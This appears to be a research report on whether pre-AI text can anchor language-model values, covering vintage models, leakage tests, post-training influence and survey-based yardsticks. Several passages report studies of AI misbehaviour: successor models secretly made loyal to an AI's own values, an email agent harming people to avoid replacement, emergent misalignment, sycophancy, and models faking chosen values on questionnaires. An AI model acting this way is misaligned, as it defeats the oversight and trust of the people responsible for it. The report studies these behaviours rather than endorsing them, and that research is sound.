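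AI can also enter at the cleaning stage. For Institutional Books, a Microsoft model called Phi-4 labelled about 235,000 lines of scanned text as paragraphs, headings, page numbers, noise and so on. A small classifier trained on these labels then helped clean about 860,000 volumes. This probably had little effect on the books' content, since the cleaning removed only about 1% of the characters, and the dataset also includes the uncleaned text. But a developer who wants to certify a corpus as free of AI influence would have to record such steps.

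### Testing a model for leaks

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's corpus with stricter rules than most. Nearly 98% of its 54 billion tokens come from Institutional Books, and the rest includes British parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from London's Old Bailey. They kept only the Institutional Books volumes with OCR quality scores above 92, and dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters from those volumes. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the whole corpus. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have contained tokens for modern words.

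These rules and the early cutoff date excluded a lot of text. Institutional Books has about 106 billion tokens of English, and only about 53 billion of them remained, although the two projects count tokens differently. Because the corpus was small, the researchers trained the model on it about 2.6 times over.

They then tested the model for knowledge of events after its cutoff date, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first measure was surprise, defined as −log₂(p)/n bits per byte, where p is the probability the model assigns to a description of an event and n is the description's length in bytes. TypewriterLM's average was 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. For a 100-character description, that difference means the model assigns the later event a probability about a hundred billion times lower. This is good evidence that nearly all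 of the corpus is old, but an average over hundreds of events would barely change if the corpus included text about a few of the later ones.

For the second measure, recall, the researchers asked each model whether it knew about an event and when it took place. They excluded events whose description gave away the year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could not answer correctly, leaving 1,744. The same Gemini model marked the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct detail not in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail.

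| Model | Events before cutoff: strict | Events before cutoff: relaxed | Events after cutoff: strict | Events after cutoff: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller instruction set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The last two columns may understate leakage, because a model that remembers little will also reveal little of what has leaked. Under the strict rule, TypewriterLM recalled about one in sixteen of the events it should have known, so it could have read about many later events without being able to describe them. The test also missed known leaks. It gave talkie 0.0% under the strict rule, though talkie's developers had found that the model knew about the aftermath of the Second World War, and in a previous run of the same test it had correctly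 dated the New Deal to 1933.

The test covers only facts, which is a more serious gap for anyone building an anchor. Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model, and that finding them would require someone to draw out the relevant answers and judge them. Such judgments can be unreliable. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, five current language models assessed the same 301 passages for prejudice under a written criterion, and the highest rate they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

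### What would change with a 2022 cutoff

A developer who stopped at 2022 would avoid most of the scanning problem, because web pages are already digital. Printed books from 2020 or 2021 would still need scanning, but clean modern type is much easier to read than a worn newspaper from 1856. The model could also process modern prose and would lack only a few years of knowledge, so standard tests would be a fairer measure of its ability than of talkie's.

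The closest existing examples are families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. Researchers built them mainly for finance, where a model trained on text about a market crash can't be used to test fairly whether anyone could have predicted it. According to Luo and colleagues, these models trained on about 100 billion tokens per cutoff year, and the largest has 4 billion parameters. They show that the method works at a small scale, but not how a frontier model trained this way would perform.

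Wrong dates would remain a problem. A forum thread that began in 2019 may contain replies from 2024, just as a series that began in 1789 contains volumes from the 1960s. An article may also have been edited after its first publication date. Dated web snapshots avoid this, but a developer who adds journals, forums or document collections from other sources would have to check what their dates refer to.

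Leaks would also be harder to find. Text from long after 1930 can often be recognized by its vocabulary or the events it mentions. A recipe or an advice column that a chatbot wrote in 2023 may contain nothing that a person could not have written in 2019, so if it carried the wrong date, neither an n-gram filter nor a quiz about events would catch it. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens with the same share of late material as the Polish one would contain between 4 and 38 billion tokens of it. That would be a tiny part of the training data, and only some of it would be AI-written, but the upper figure is more than two thirds the size of TypewriterLM's entire corpus.

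## Does a clean pretraining corpus stay clean through later training?

Post-training teaches a base model, one fresh from pretraining, to answer questions and follow instructions, but there are no chat transcripts from 1930 to train it on. The developers of talkie and TypewriterLM both used current AI models to help with this step, so AI influence could re-enter despite the filtering of the pretraining corpus.

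### How talkie learned to hold a conversation

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made sets of instructions and answers because these would have taught talkie modern facts, a modern style and modern ideas of how a chat assistant behaves. Instead, they fine-tuned the base model on question-and-answer pairs made from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. This fine-tuning could itself help anchor the model's values, since an etiquette manual from 1859 states directly how its author thought people should behave.

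The model still needed to get better at following instructions. The researchers generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document or continuing a conversation, and talkie wrote answers to them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers trained talkie on these judgments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For each pair of answers, the standard form of DPO reduces

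−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where Δ₊ is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since this training began, Δ₋ is the same change for the rejected answer, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Talkie wrote both answers, so Claude didn't need to supply a word of them. Its influence came from deciding which answer counted as the preferred one.

During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on a separate set of test prompts. Some of that rise may reflect Claude's preferences, because the same model was used to train talkie and to grade it. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned talkie on a selection of conversations they had generated between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

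Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered-list format of popular websites. That habit is easy to spot. But if Claude had also favoured gentler answers about crime or more even-handed ones about religion, talkie could have learned those preferences the same way, and nobody would know without testing for them.

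*Timeo Danaos* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a change of this kind. When asked about the Catholic Church and liberal democracy, the conversational version of talkie apparently used ideas from after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s. The evidence is weak because it rests on two tests, some later text had also leaked into talkie's pretraining corpus, and some nineteenth-century Catholics already defended liberal democracy. A better test would put the same questions to the base model and the conversational version, since pretraining leaks would affect both.

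For future versions, Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage base models as the judges. This would remove Claude's preferences, but the feedback would still come from an AI, and nobody would have chosen that AI's preferences. A base model that follows instructions poorly may also be bad at judging how well another model follows them.

### Answers built from old words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's post-training by restricting the answers. They accepted an answer only if each of its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913 or in a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke these rules, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

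They began with 1,000 answers that an AI judge had ranked highly. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked the questions for anachronisms. The researchers then trained their own base model on these examples to write questions for many more answers, and an AI judge filtered the results to 287,860 pairs. They also made a version of the small set with 30 longer dialogues added. Half came from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864 and used the speakers' exact words as the model's answers.

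The rule is good at excluding modern vocabulary and facts, so an answer can't mention penicillin unless the passage does. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer keeps the passage's meaning. Suppose a passage states that a wife should obey her husband, but that a soldier should not obey an unlawful order. An answer could use only words from that passage and still say "a wife should not obey her husband".

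The choice of questions matters too. A paragraph on the duties of servants could answer either "How should servants behave?" or "What did employers expect of servants?", but only the first pairing trains the model to state the old view as its own. An AI judge may also drop answers because their opinions are unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues greatly reduced the amount of AI-written text in post-training but still used AI for some of the selection.

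Inspecting the text may not reveal all of this influence. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment, for example towards Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, can pass between different families of models through normal-looking text. A date check or a list of modern words would not catch such an effect. These findings concern text that a model wrote, so they are more relevant to talkie's conversations with Claude Opus than to Claude Sonnet's ratings.

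### How far pretraining shapes later behaviour

This would matter less if pretraining settled a model's values and post-training changed only its style. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining matters for one kind of value, an AI's willingness to deceive people, seek power or resist control. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

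The researchers then described thousands of situations and asked each model to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the middle column but not those in the last column.

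| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data helped, and a 1930 cutoff does much the same filtering automatically. A 2021 cutoff does not, because HAL 9000 and years of writing about dangerous AI predate it. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better than removing discussion of AI, but AI models wrote those documents, so a strictly human corpus would have to exclude them. Most of the benefit came from adding about 500 million tokens of such text at the very end of pretraining. Even that amount is as long as several thousand novels, which is a lot to commission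 from human writers.

The differences partly persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, so a cleaner corpus doesn't always produce a better-behaved model.

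OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers added about 340 million tokens during midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model was trained on documents about good AI behaviour, another on documents about bad behaviour, and a third skipped the stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

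On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests using more realistic chats, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same, and both generally matched or beat the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, which had more effect than the documents.

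This experiment tests a small addition to a modern corpus. A model trained entirely on books from before 1913 might keep more of its original outlook, but a developer shouldn't count on that after heavy reinforcement learning. Deliberate training can also change a model's values late in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover.

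Earlier text can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on different synthetic documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

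A similar effect appeared in tests where a model, acting as a company's email agent, could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training first on documents about the intended principles and then on example conversations cut one model's rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5%, and neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. On another model, though, training on example conversations that included reasoning worked nearly as well as the two steps combined when there was much more fine-tuning data.

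A developer therefore can't anchor a model's values by controlling only the preference data, because the same data can teach different values to models that have read different things. A clean pretraining corpus isn't enough either, because a small set of AI-written documents read afterward could change how the model interprets its post-training. In some of these tests, Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, about one six-thousandth the size of talkie's corpus.

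### Side effects of preference training

Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a typical preference pair express nearly the same values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the answers differ. They took four existing preference datasets, used a language model to label the values in each answer, and selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a chosen value. They always treated that answer as preferred, even if the original judge had rejected it. They trained eight models this way on 15 values, one value at a time.

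Training on one value also made models express related values, and occasionally contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any value made them use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. Human annotators found the labelled value in about 77% of the examples they checked, but in only 38% of those for empathy, perhaps because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic. The side effects could also come partly from other features of the chosen answers. Either way, raters who pick the more honest answer may also be teaching a model to flatter its users.

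Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured such side effects for 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained models on single values and scored each effect as the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed. If a model acted honestly in 60% of test scenarios, and in 80% after training on fairness, the score for honesty would be (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best method, which used the model's internal activity, reached 0.45. So even if people wrote and approved every value on a list, they could still have little idea what else the training would change.

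### Does pre-AI text protect against later bad training?

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a difficult case for the idea that training on pre-AI text makes a model safer because the model never reads about rogue AI and so has no such character to imitate.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict much of this behaviour from how close a test prompt was to the harmful examples in the base model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. If so, removing evil AI characters from pretraining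 would not remove the cause. Tice and colleagues also found that their changes to pretraining did not reduce emergent misalignment.

talkie's base model is a good subject for testing this, since it has read almost nothing about AI and has had no feedback from Claude. If harmful training on a narrow task makes even this model behave badly in general, modern stories about AI can't be necessary for the effect. Books from before 1931 offer plenty of poisoners, swindlers and tyrants to imitate. Pre-AI text would then still be useful as a record of older values, but it would not make a model safe from a harmful dataset later in training.

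### What a fully human chain would require

To keep AI judgments out of the whole process, a developer would need to replace AI models at every stage where they now write, select or mark text. Old documents could supply many of the answers for fine-tuning, as the parliamentary debates did for TypewriterLM, but people would have to write the questions and choose the passages. People would also have to supply the preference data without AI help. Existing datasets may be unsuitable, because AI models made some of the choices in those that Arora and colleagues used.

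This is feasible for a small model. If checking each question-and-answer pair takes one minute, checking all 287,860 pairs in TypewriterLM's larger set would take about 4,800 hours. Thirty people, about the size of the early rater pools that Chalkidis describes, could finish in four weeks of full-time work. Reading the rejected pairs would take additional time. Online preference training, which talkie went through, takes more work because the model keeps writing new answers that people must judge.

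Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code needs no AI judge, because a program can check the answers. But these checks contain no moral judgments, and OpenAI's results show that a model's scores on alignment tests can change during such training. People would therefore have to test the model's values again after it.

The tests would also need human authors and markers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions that Tice and colleagues used, and Liu and colleagues had a language model score their models' actions. People wouldn't have to mark every answer, because a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the share of unacceptable answers to within about three percentage points. But the result would apply only to the version tested, so even a short final round of fine-tuning, like talkie's conversations with Claude Opus, would require a new test.

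## Can old surveys and moral judgment datasets serve as a fixed yardstick?

People wrote and answered thousands of questions about values before ChatGPT existed. A developer who needs human-made tests for a finished model could start with old opinion surveys or the moral datasets that researchers built to train and test earlier AI systems.

### The surveys

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has questioned people in more than 120 societies about religion, politics, family and other subjects. The European University Institute's library lists seven waves, with the seventh running from 2017 to 2022. National teams aim for a representative sample of adults, with at least 1,000 people per country in the earlier waves and the equivalent of 1,200 in most countries in the seventh. They translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

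Interviewers ask most of the questions face to face, which makes it hard for respondents to consult a chatbot. However, the US survey in the seventh wave used the web and telephone. That wave continued into 2022, so a developer with a strict cutoff date would need to check when each country did its interviews. The data are free only for non-commercial use, so an AI company might need permission to use them.

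Researchers have turned such surveys into question sets for language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of US adults. Each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey.

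### The moral datasets

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Paid English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers then relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those that people disagreed about. About 11,000 longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

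*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 short rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Paid workers wrote them in response to 104,000 everyday situations from Reddit, short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Workers then labelled the rules in several ways, including by guessing what share of people would agree with each one, which may differ from the worker's own opinion of the rule.

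The Commonsense Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million judgments and was the training data for Delphi, a 2021 model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. Its builders compiled it from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry and part of ETHICS, so testing a model on all three would count some judgments twice. On the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

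| Source | Dates | Who answered | Size | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 1981–2022 | National samples of adults | Usually 1,000 or more people per country in each wave | Mostly multiple choice |
| OpinionQA | 2017–2021 | US adults in Pew polls | 1,498 questions | Multiple choice |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Published in 2023, from earlier surveys | People in many countries | 2,556 questions | Multiple choice |
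| ETHICS | Published in 2020 | Paid workers in three countries, Reddit users | Over 130,000 examples | Judge or rank scenarios |
| Social Chemistry 101 | November 2019 to May 2020 | Paid workers in the US | 292,000 rules | Write a rule, then label it |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Published in 2021 | Contributors to older datasets | About 1.7 million judgments | Verdict on an action |
| Moral Machine | From 2016 | Visitors to a website | About 40 million decisions | Choose between two outcomes |

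### Turning answers into a score

Moral datasets usually have a label that counts as correct, so a model's score is the share it gets right. Survey questions have no correct answer. Researchers instead compare how a model spreads its answers across the options with how people did. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used a formula from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*:

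score = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)],

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers. This distance is the least amount of moving that would turn one set into the other, counting one unit for shifting all of the answers by one option. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

For a question with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", comparing the rows' running totals from left to right gives the distance.

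| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Model | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| People, running total | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Difference | 5 points | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The differences add up to 25 points, or 0.25, and the score is 1 − 0.25/3, which is about 0.92.

High scores like that one are easy to get. A model that gave each option 25%, whatever the question, would score 0.83 on this one. A model that always chose option 4, the most popular answer, would score only 0.67. The formula therefore gives a higher score to a model that spreads its answers as a population does than to one that gives the same answer every time, as an individual person might.

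Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't account for the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the first model, which makes it the better choice for most survey questions.

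### Scores across 66 countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models against the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries and regions. They removed questions that were factual or required a nationality or life experience, leaving 144 questions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, the United States was among the closest matches and Egypt among the furthest.

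| Country | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.897 |
| Chile | 0.895 |
| Germany | 0.854 |
| China | 0.817 |
| Myanmar | 0.788 |
| Egypt | 0.786 |

If every question had four options, the scores would mean an average distance of about 0.3 from US opinion and about 0.64 from Egyptian opinion, so the model was roughly twice as far from Egyptian opinion. It was also further from Chinese opinion than from American, even though a Chinese company made it. The researchers suggest that English and Spanish text dominates the training data, but they admit this doesn't explain the high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia.

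They also compared the models with a simple baseline, the average of the human answers across countries. This average matched most countries, including Chile, better than DeepSeek-R1 did. So a high score for a country may simply mean that its people hold fairly typical views.

These scores measure how well a model predicts human answers, not what the model itself values. The prompt told each model to give the distribution of answers "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". A good sociologist could do well on this task for Egypt without sharing Egyptians' views. To find out what a model itself favours, a developer has to ask for its own answer many times and count the results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* came closer to this by recording the probability that a model gave to each option. Each of the 60 demographic groups it studied was closer to overall US opinion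 than any of the nine models was.

### Popular opinion and what is right

One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether men make better business executives than women. If 30% of a country's people strongly agree, a model must strongly agree 30% of the time to get a perfect score. Few developers would want that. OpinionQA's creators call their dataset a probe and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise.

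ETHICS partly avoids this problem by using only cases that are clear to nearly everyone. Stealing from a blind man's cup is wrong on almost any moral view, so a model that approved of it would be worrying whatever one thinks about majority opinion. But Hendrycks and colleagues left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, where a persuasive chatbot may be able to change people's views most easily. ETHICS would not detect a model's shift from neutrality to firm support for the death penalty.

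Even the clear cases are less universal than they look. Indian annotators agreed with the everyday-morality labels in ETHICS 93.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or differences in English, but some probably reflects real moral differences. In another part of ETHICS, workers ranked how pleasant various experiences would be for a typical person from the US, so those labels aren't meant to represent everyone.

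An old survey is useful as a fixed point of comparison even if the opinions in it are mistaken. A developer can measure how far a model has moved from the answers people gave in 2018 without claiming that those people were right. The developer has to judge separately whether the movement is good or bad, because no score can determine that.

### Memorised questions

All of these questions are public, so models may have read them in training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 21 models, using four published questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and antisocial traits. They removed the most informative word from each item and asked the models to supply it. GPT-5 gave the right word 79% of the time, and the average across models was 39%.

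Some of these answers could be good guesses. When the models had to reconstruct a whole item from its number, their average attempt was no closer to the original (similarity 0.31) than a general description of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, which is harder to explain without memorization.

Han and colleagues also told the models to aim for a particular score. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points per item, on scales of five or six points, where random answers would miss by about 2. A person who understood the questionnaire could do this too, so it doesn't prove memorisation. But it means a capable model can present almost any set of values on such a test if its training has given it a reason to.

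Recalling survey items doesn't always improve a model's score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents and found that 22 of them never recalled an item accurately. Models that recalled more did not match people better (the rank correlation between recall and score was −0.04). However, at least some of the items were in Lithuanian, and models have probably seen English questionnaires much more often. Neither study tested the World Values Survey, ETHICS or Social Chemistry.

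A common check for memorisation is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found that accuracy on the ethics questions fell by 20 percentage points when the wording was indirect. The new versions may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

Rewording an opinion survey question also breaks its link to the human answers, because small changes in wording can affect what people say and nobody can ask the people of 2018 the new version. A developer could ask a model both versions and compare only its answers to the original with the human ones. If the model's answers change a lot between two wordings that mean the same thing, its score on the original is suspect.

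### Answers and conduct

A model that picks "strongly disagree" when asked whether lying is acceptable may still lie while trying to finish a task. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* leaves open whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to ordinary conversation. It also reports that some models refused only 1–2% of the time when questions had lettered options, even though developers encourage models not to take sides on contentious issues, which suggests that the measured opinions may not carry over.

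In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, models that differed on short questions did not differ significantly as agents, which is another reason for doubt. A more basic problem, which Durmus and colleagues point out, is that social scientists designed these surveys for people, and it is uncertain what the answers measure in a language model.

Surveys of people have a similar weakness, since people don't always act on the values they report. A change in a model's answers is still informative. If a new version answers 30 questions about immigration differently, something in its training has probably affected how it handles the subject, and a developer would have good reason to examine its conversations and its behaviour in realistic tasks. Unchanged answers are less informative, because the model's conduct could have changed even if its answers didn't.

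### Whose judgments the data record

Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules, but most have labels from only one person. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied the 400 rules that each had labels from 50 people, drawn from a pool of 100 US-based workers. They measured the workers' agreement about each rule's popularity at −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

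This means that a single worker's label is a poor guide to how another worker would rate the same rule relative to the other rules. A developer who used the full dataset as a yardstick would often be comparing a model with one person's guess about what Americans think. The workers didn't necessarily have very different morals, though. If most of them rated most rules as popular, the statistic could be close to zero even though their answers were similar.

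More answers do not make up for an unrepresentative sample. The Moral Machine's 40 million decisions came from whoever visited its website, many of them young, male and college-educated. A random sample of 1,200 people can estimate a percentage to within about three points, so the much smaller World Values Survey is the better source for what a country thinks. A developer could have a representative sample of people relabel a few hundred items from ETHICS and Social Chemistry, but the new labels would not be pre-AI.

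National averages also hide disagreement within a country. The scoring formula captures some of this disagreement because it compares whole distributions, but it does not record who gave which answer. Two countries could have the same distribution of answers to a question about religion even if opinion split by age in one and by region in the other. OpinionQA provides more detail because it keeps the answers of 60 groups separate.

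### Training target or alarm

These sources can be used as a target that a model learns to match, or as an alarm that shows when its values have changed. The case for using them as a target is weak. Training on the questions would make the score useless as an independent check, and the model might learn the answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The model would also copy the prejudices of the people surveyed. Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", and thought it too small to teach a model morality soundly.

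If the data serve only as an alarm, the old answers don't have to be right or complete, but the developer has to keep the questions out of training as far as possible and ask them the same way each time. Language alone can change the result. GPT-4's score for China rose from 0.815 to 0.853 when Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked in Chinese. Shuffling the options had less effect on the ranking of countries, and the original and shuffled versions had correlations of at least 0.96 for every model.

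The overall score is also too coarse to serve as the alarm, because it can stay the same when a model's answers change. Suppose the model in the earlier example is replaced by a new version that answers 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. The new version also scores 0.92, because it is as far from the people as the old one was, but in the opposite direction. The distance between the two versions is 0.5, twice the distance of either from the people.

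Averaging can hide large changes too. If a model went from a perfect match to the worst possible match on one question out of 144, its average would fall by only 0.007. Comparing each new version with the previous one question by question is therefore better, with the human answers used to see which changes moved the model's answers away from people's.

A developer can run the same check earlier, on the reward model that scores answers during training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every option for 493 OpinionQA questions and turned the scores into probabilities. The reward models differed in how well they matched the public overall, but the ranking of demographic groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.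 By contrast, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found OpenAI's feedback-trained models closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The two studies used different models, so the contrast doesn't show that values change between the reward model and the finished assistant. A developer could find out by running both tests on one system.

The date of the survey also affects the result. On 75 questions that appeared in the last three waves, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the seventh wave better than the two before it. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that this is because most online text, and the ratings people give model answers, are recent. Their method may exaggerate the trend, since they chose the countries for this comparison by how well the models matched them in the seventh wave. Still, a developer who used an older wave as the yardstick should expect a lower initial score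 and watch for changes from that score.

Old surveys can also help detect changes in people's values. If a developer puts the old questions to a new sample and finds that the public has moved towards the model's answers, AI influence is only one possible cause. Comparing daily chatbot users with people who never use chatbots would narrow this down, although the two groups probably differed beforehand. The new survey would need face-to-face interviews where possible, because AI may write some answers to an online questionnaire.

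## How fast do values fixed at a past date go out of date?

Staleness is the gap between the values recorded in an anchor and the values people hold now. It varies with the issue as well as the anchor's age, and long-running opinion polls give an idea of how much.

### How quickly opinions change

According to Gallup (2026), the share of US adults who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. It was still 71% in 2023 but had fallen to 65% by 2026. Views of adultery have hardly changed. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that 7% of Americans found extramarital affairs morally acceptable in 2001 and 8% in 2025.

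Opinion on immigration has reversed more than once. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the share of people who wanted less immigration fell from 65% in June 1995 to 28% in 2020. It then rose to 55% in 2024, before dropping to 30% in 2025 and 29% in 2026.

The table shows how an anchor made from Gallup's 2021 answers would have aged.

| Answer | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 70% | 69% | 65% |
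| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 46% | 44% | 38% |
| Immigration should decrease | 31% | 55% | 29% |
| Immigration is a good thing for the country | 75% | 64% | 73% |

Each figure has a sampling error of about four or five points either way, so the smallest differences mean little. On the level of immigration, the anchor would have been off by 24 points in 2024 but by only 2 points in 2026. An anchor can therefore get closer to current opinion as it ages, if opinion moves back towards where it was when the anchor was set.

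Extending a past trend is risky too. Projecting the 1996–2022 rise in support for same-sex marriage forward to 2026 gives about 78%, which is 13 points too high. Using the 2022 figure unchanged would have been off by 6 points.

It is also hard to predict which opinions will stay stable. In 2025, 90% of Americans found birth control morally acceptable, and the figure had not changed significantly since Gallup first asked in 2012. In 2026 it was 83%, a record low. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five out of 20 behaviours, including birth control, fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. Some of these drops may be temporary.

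A change of survey method can look like a change of opinion. Gallup found that support for the death penalty was 42% in 1966 and 80% in 1994 (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). It is now 49%, Gallup's first reading below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). But in a mostly online panel run by the Pew Research Center (2026), support rose from 60% in April 2021 to 66% in July 2026. Pew finds more support online than by telephone. A developer who compared Pew's 2021 figure with Gallup's latest would conclude that support had fallen by 11 points, even though it rose by 6 points in Pew's own panel.

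### Models that lag without an anchor

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested whether models trained on recent text avoid going out of date. The tests, run in September 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, none of which had a deliberately frozen corpus.

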